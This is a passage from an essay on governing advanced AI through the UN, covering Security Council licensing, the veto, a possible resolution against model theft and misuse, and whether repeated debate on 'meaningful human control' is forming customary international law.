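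A similar division could suit AI. The Council would order states to license the most capable models, and a technical body would decide what the tests should contain. If the veto prevented the order, the technical body could still start work. But its standards would need backing comparable to the banks' caution, such as limits on access to chips, data centres or large markets. The United States and its allies control much of that access, so they could pressure other countries more easily than anyone could pressure them.

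The veto does not rule out every binding text. The United States and China both have reasons to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, so a resolution requiring states to protect models against theft and punish anyone who uses them to make weapons might pass. It would resemble Resolution 1540 much more than the hypothetical text does. But it would not limit what the leading companies develop, which is what most worries Bengio and many of the other scientists.

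### Whether repeated debate is creating law

Binding rules might also develop from debates, if the NYU Center on International Cooperation is right that repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" helps to form customary law. The Center thinks repetition in Council debates, Assembly resolutions and the Secretary-General's reports builds both state practice and *opinio juris*, states' belief that the law requires the practice.

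The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the General Assembly elects, concluded in 2018 that governments' statements can count as state practice and that their public statements can also show *opinio juris* (acceptance of a practice as law). A diplomat's speech in the Council therefore has some legal value. A Secretary-General's report has less, because it gives the view of a UN official, not a government.

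Counting how often speakers use a phrase is not enough to show that a rule exists, since many of them are calling for a new one. Some of the states building autonomous weapons also oppose negotiating such a rule. In October 2026, Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the Assembly's call for negotiations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), and the following month North Korea boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo system.

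UN debate has quickly contributed to new law when the states that had the technology supported it. In 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space, including that no country could claim the Moon as its territory. The Soviet Union and the United States, the only countries then putting people into space, supported the declaration. Four years later its main principles became a treaty. The two leading AI powers have not endorsed any comparable set of legal principles for advanced AI.

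The phrase "meaningful human control" also concerns the use of force. If such control became a requirement of customary law, an army might have to keep a person in charge of its weapons, but a company would still have no duty to test a civilian model before releasing it.

The Center argues more convincingly that repetition prepares language for a later treaty, as the 1963 declaration did for outer space.
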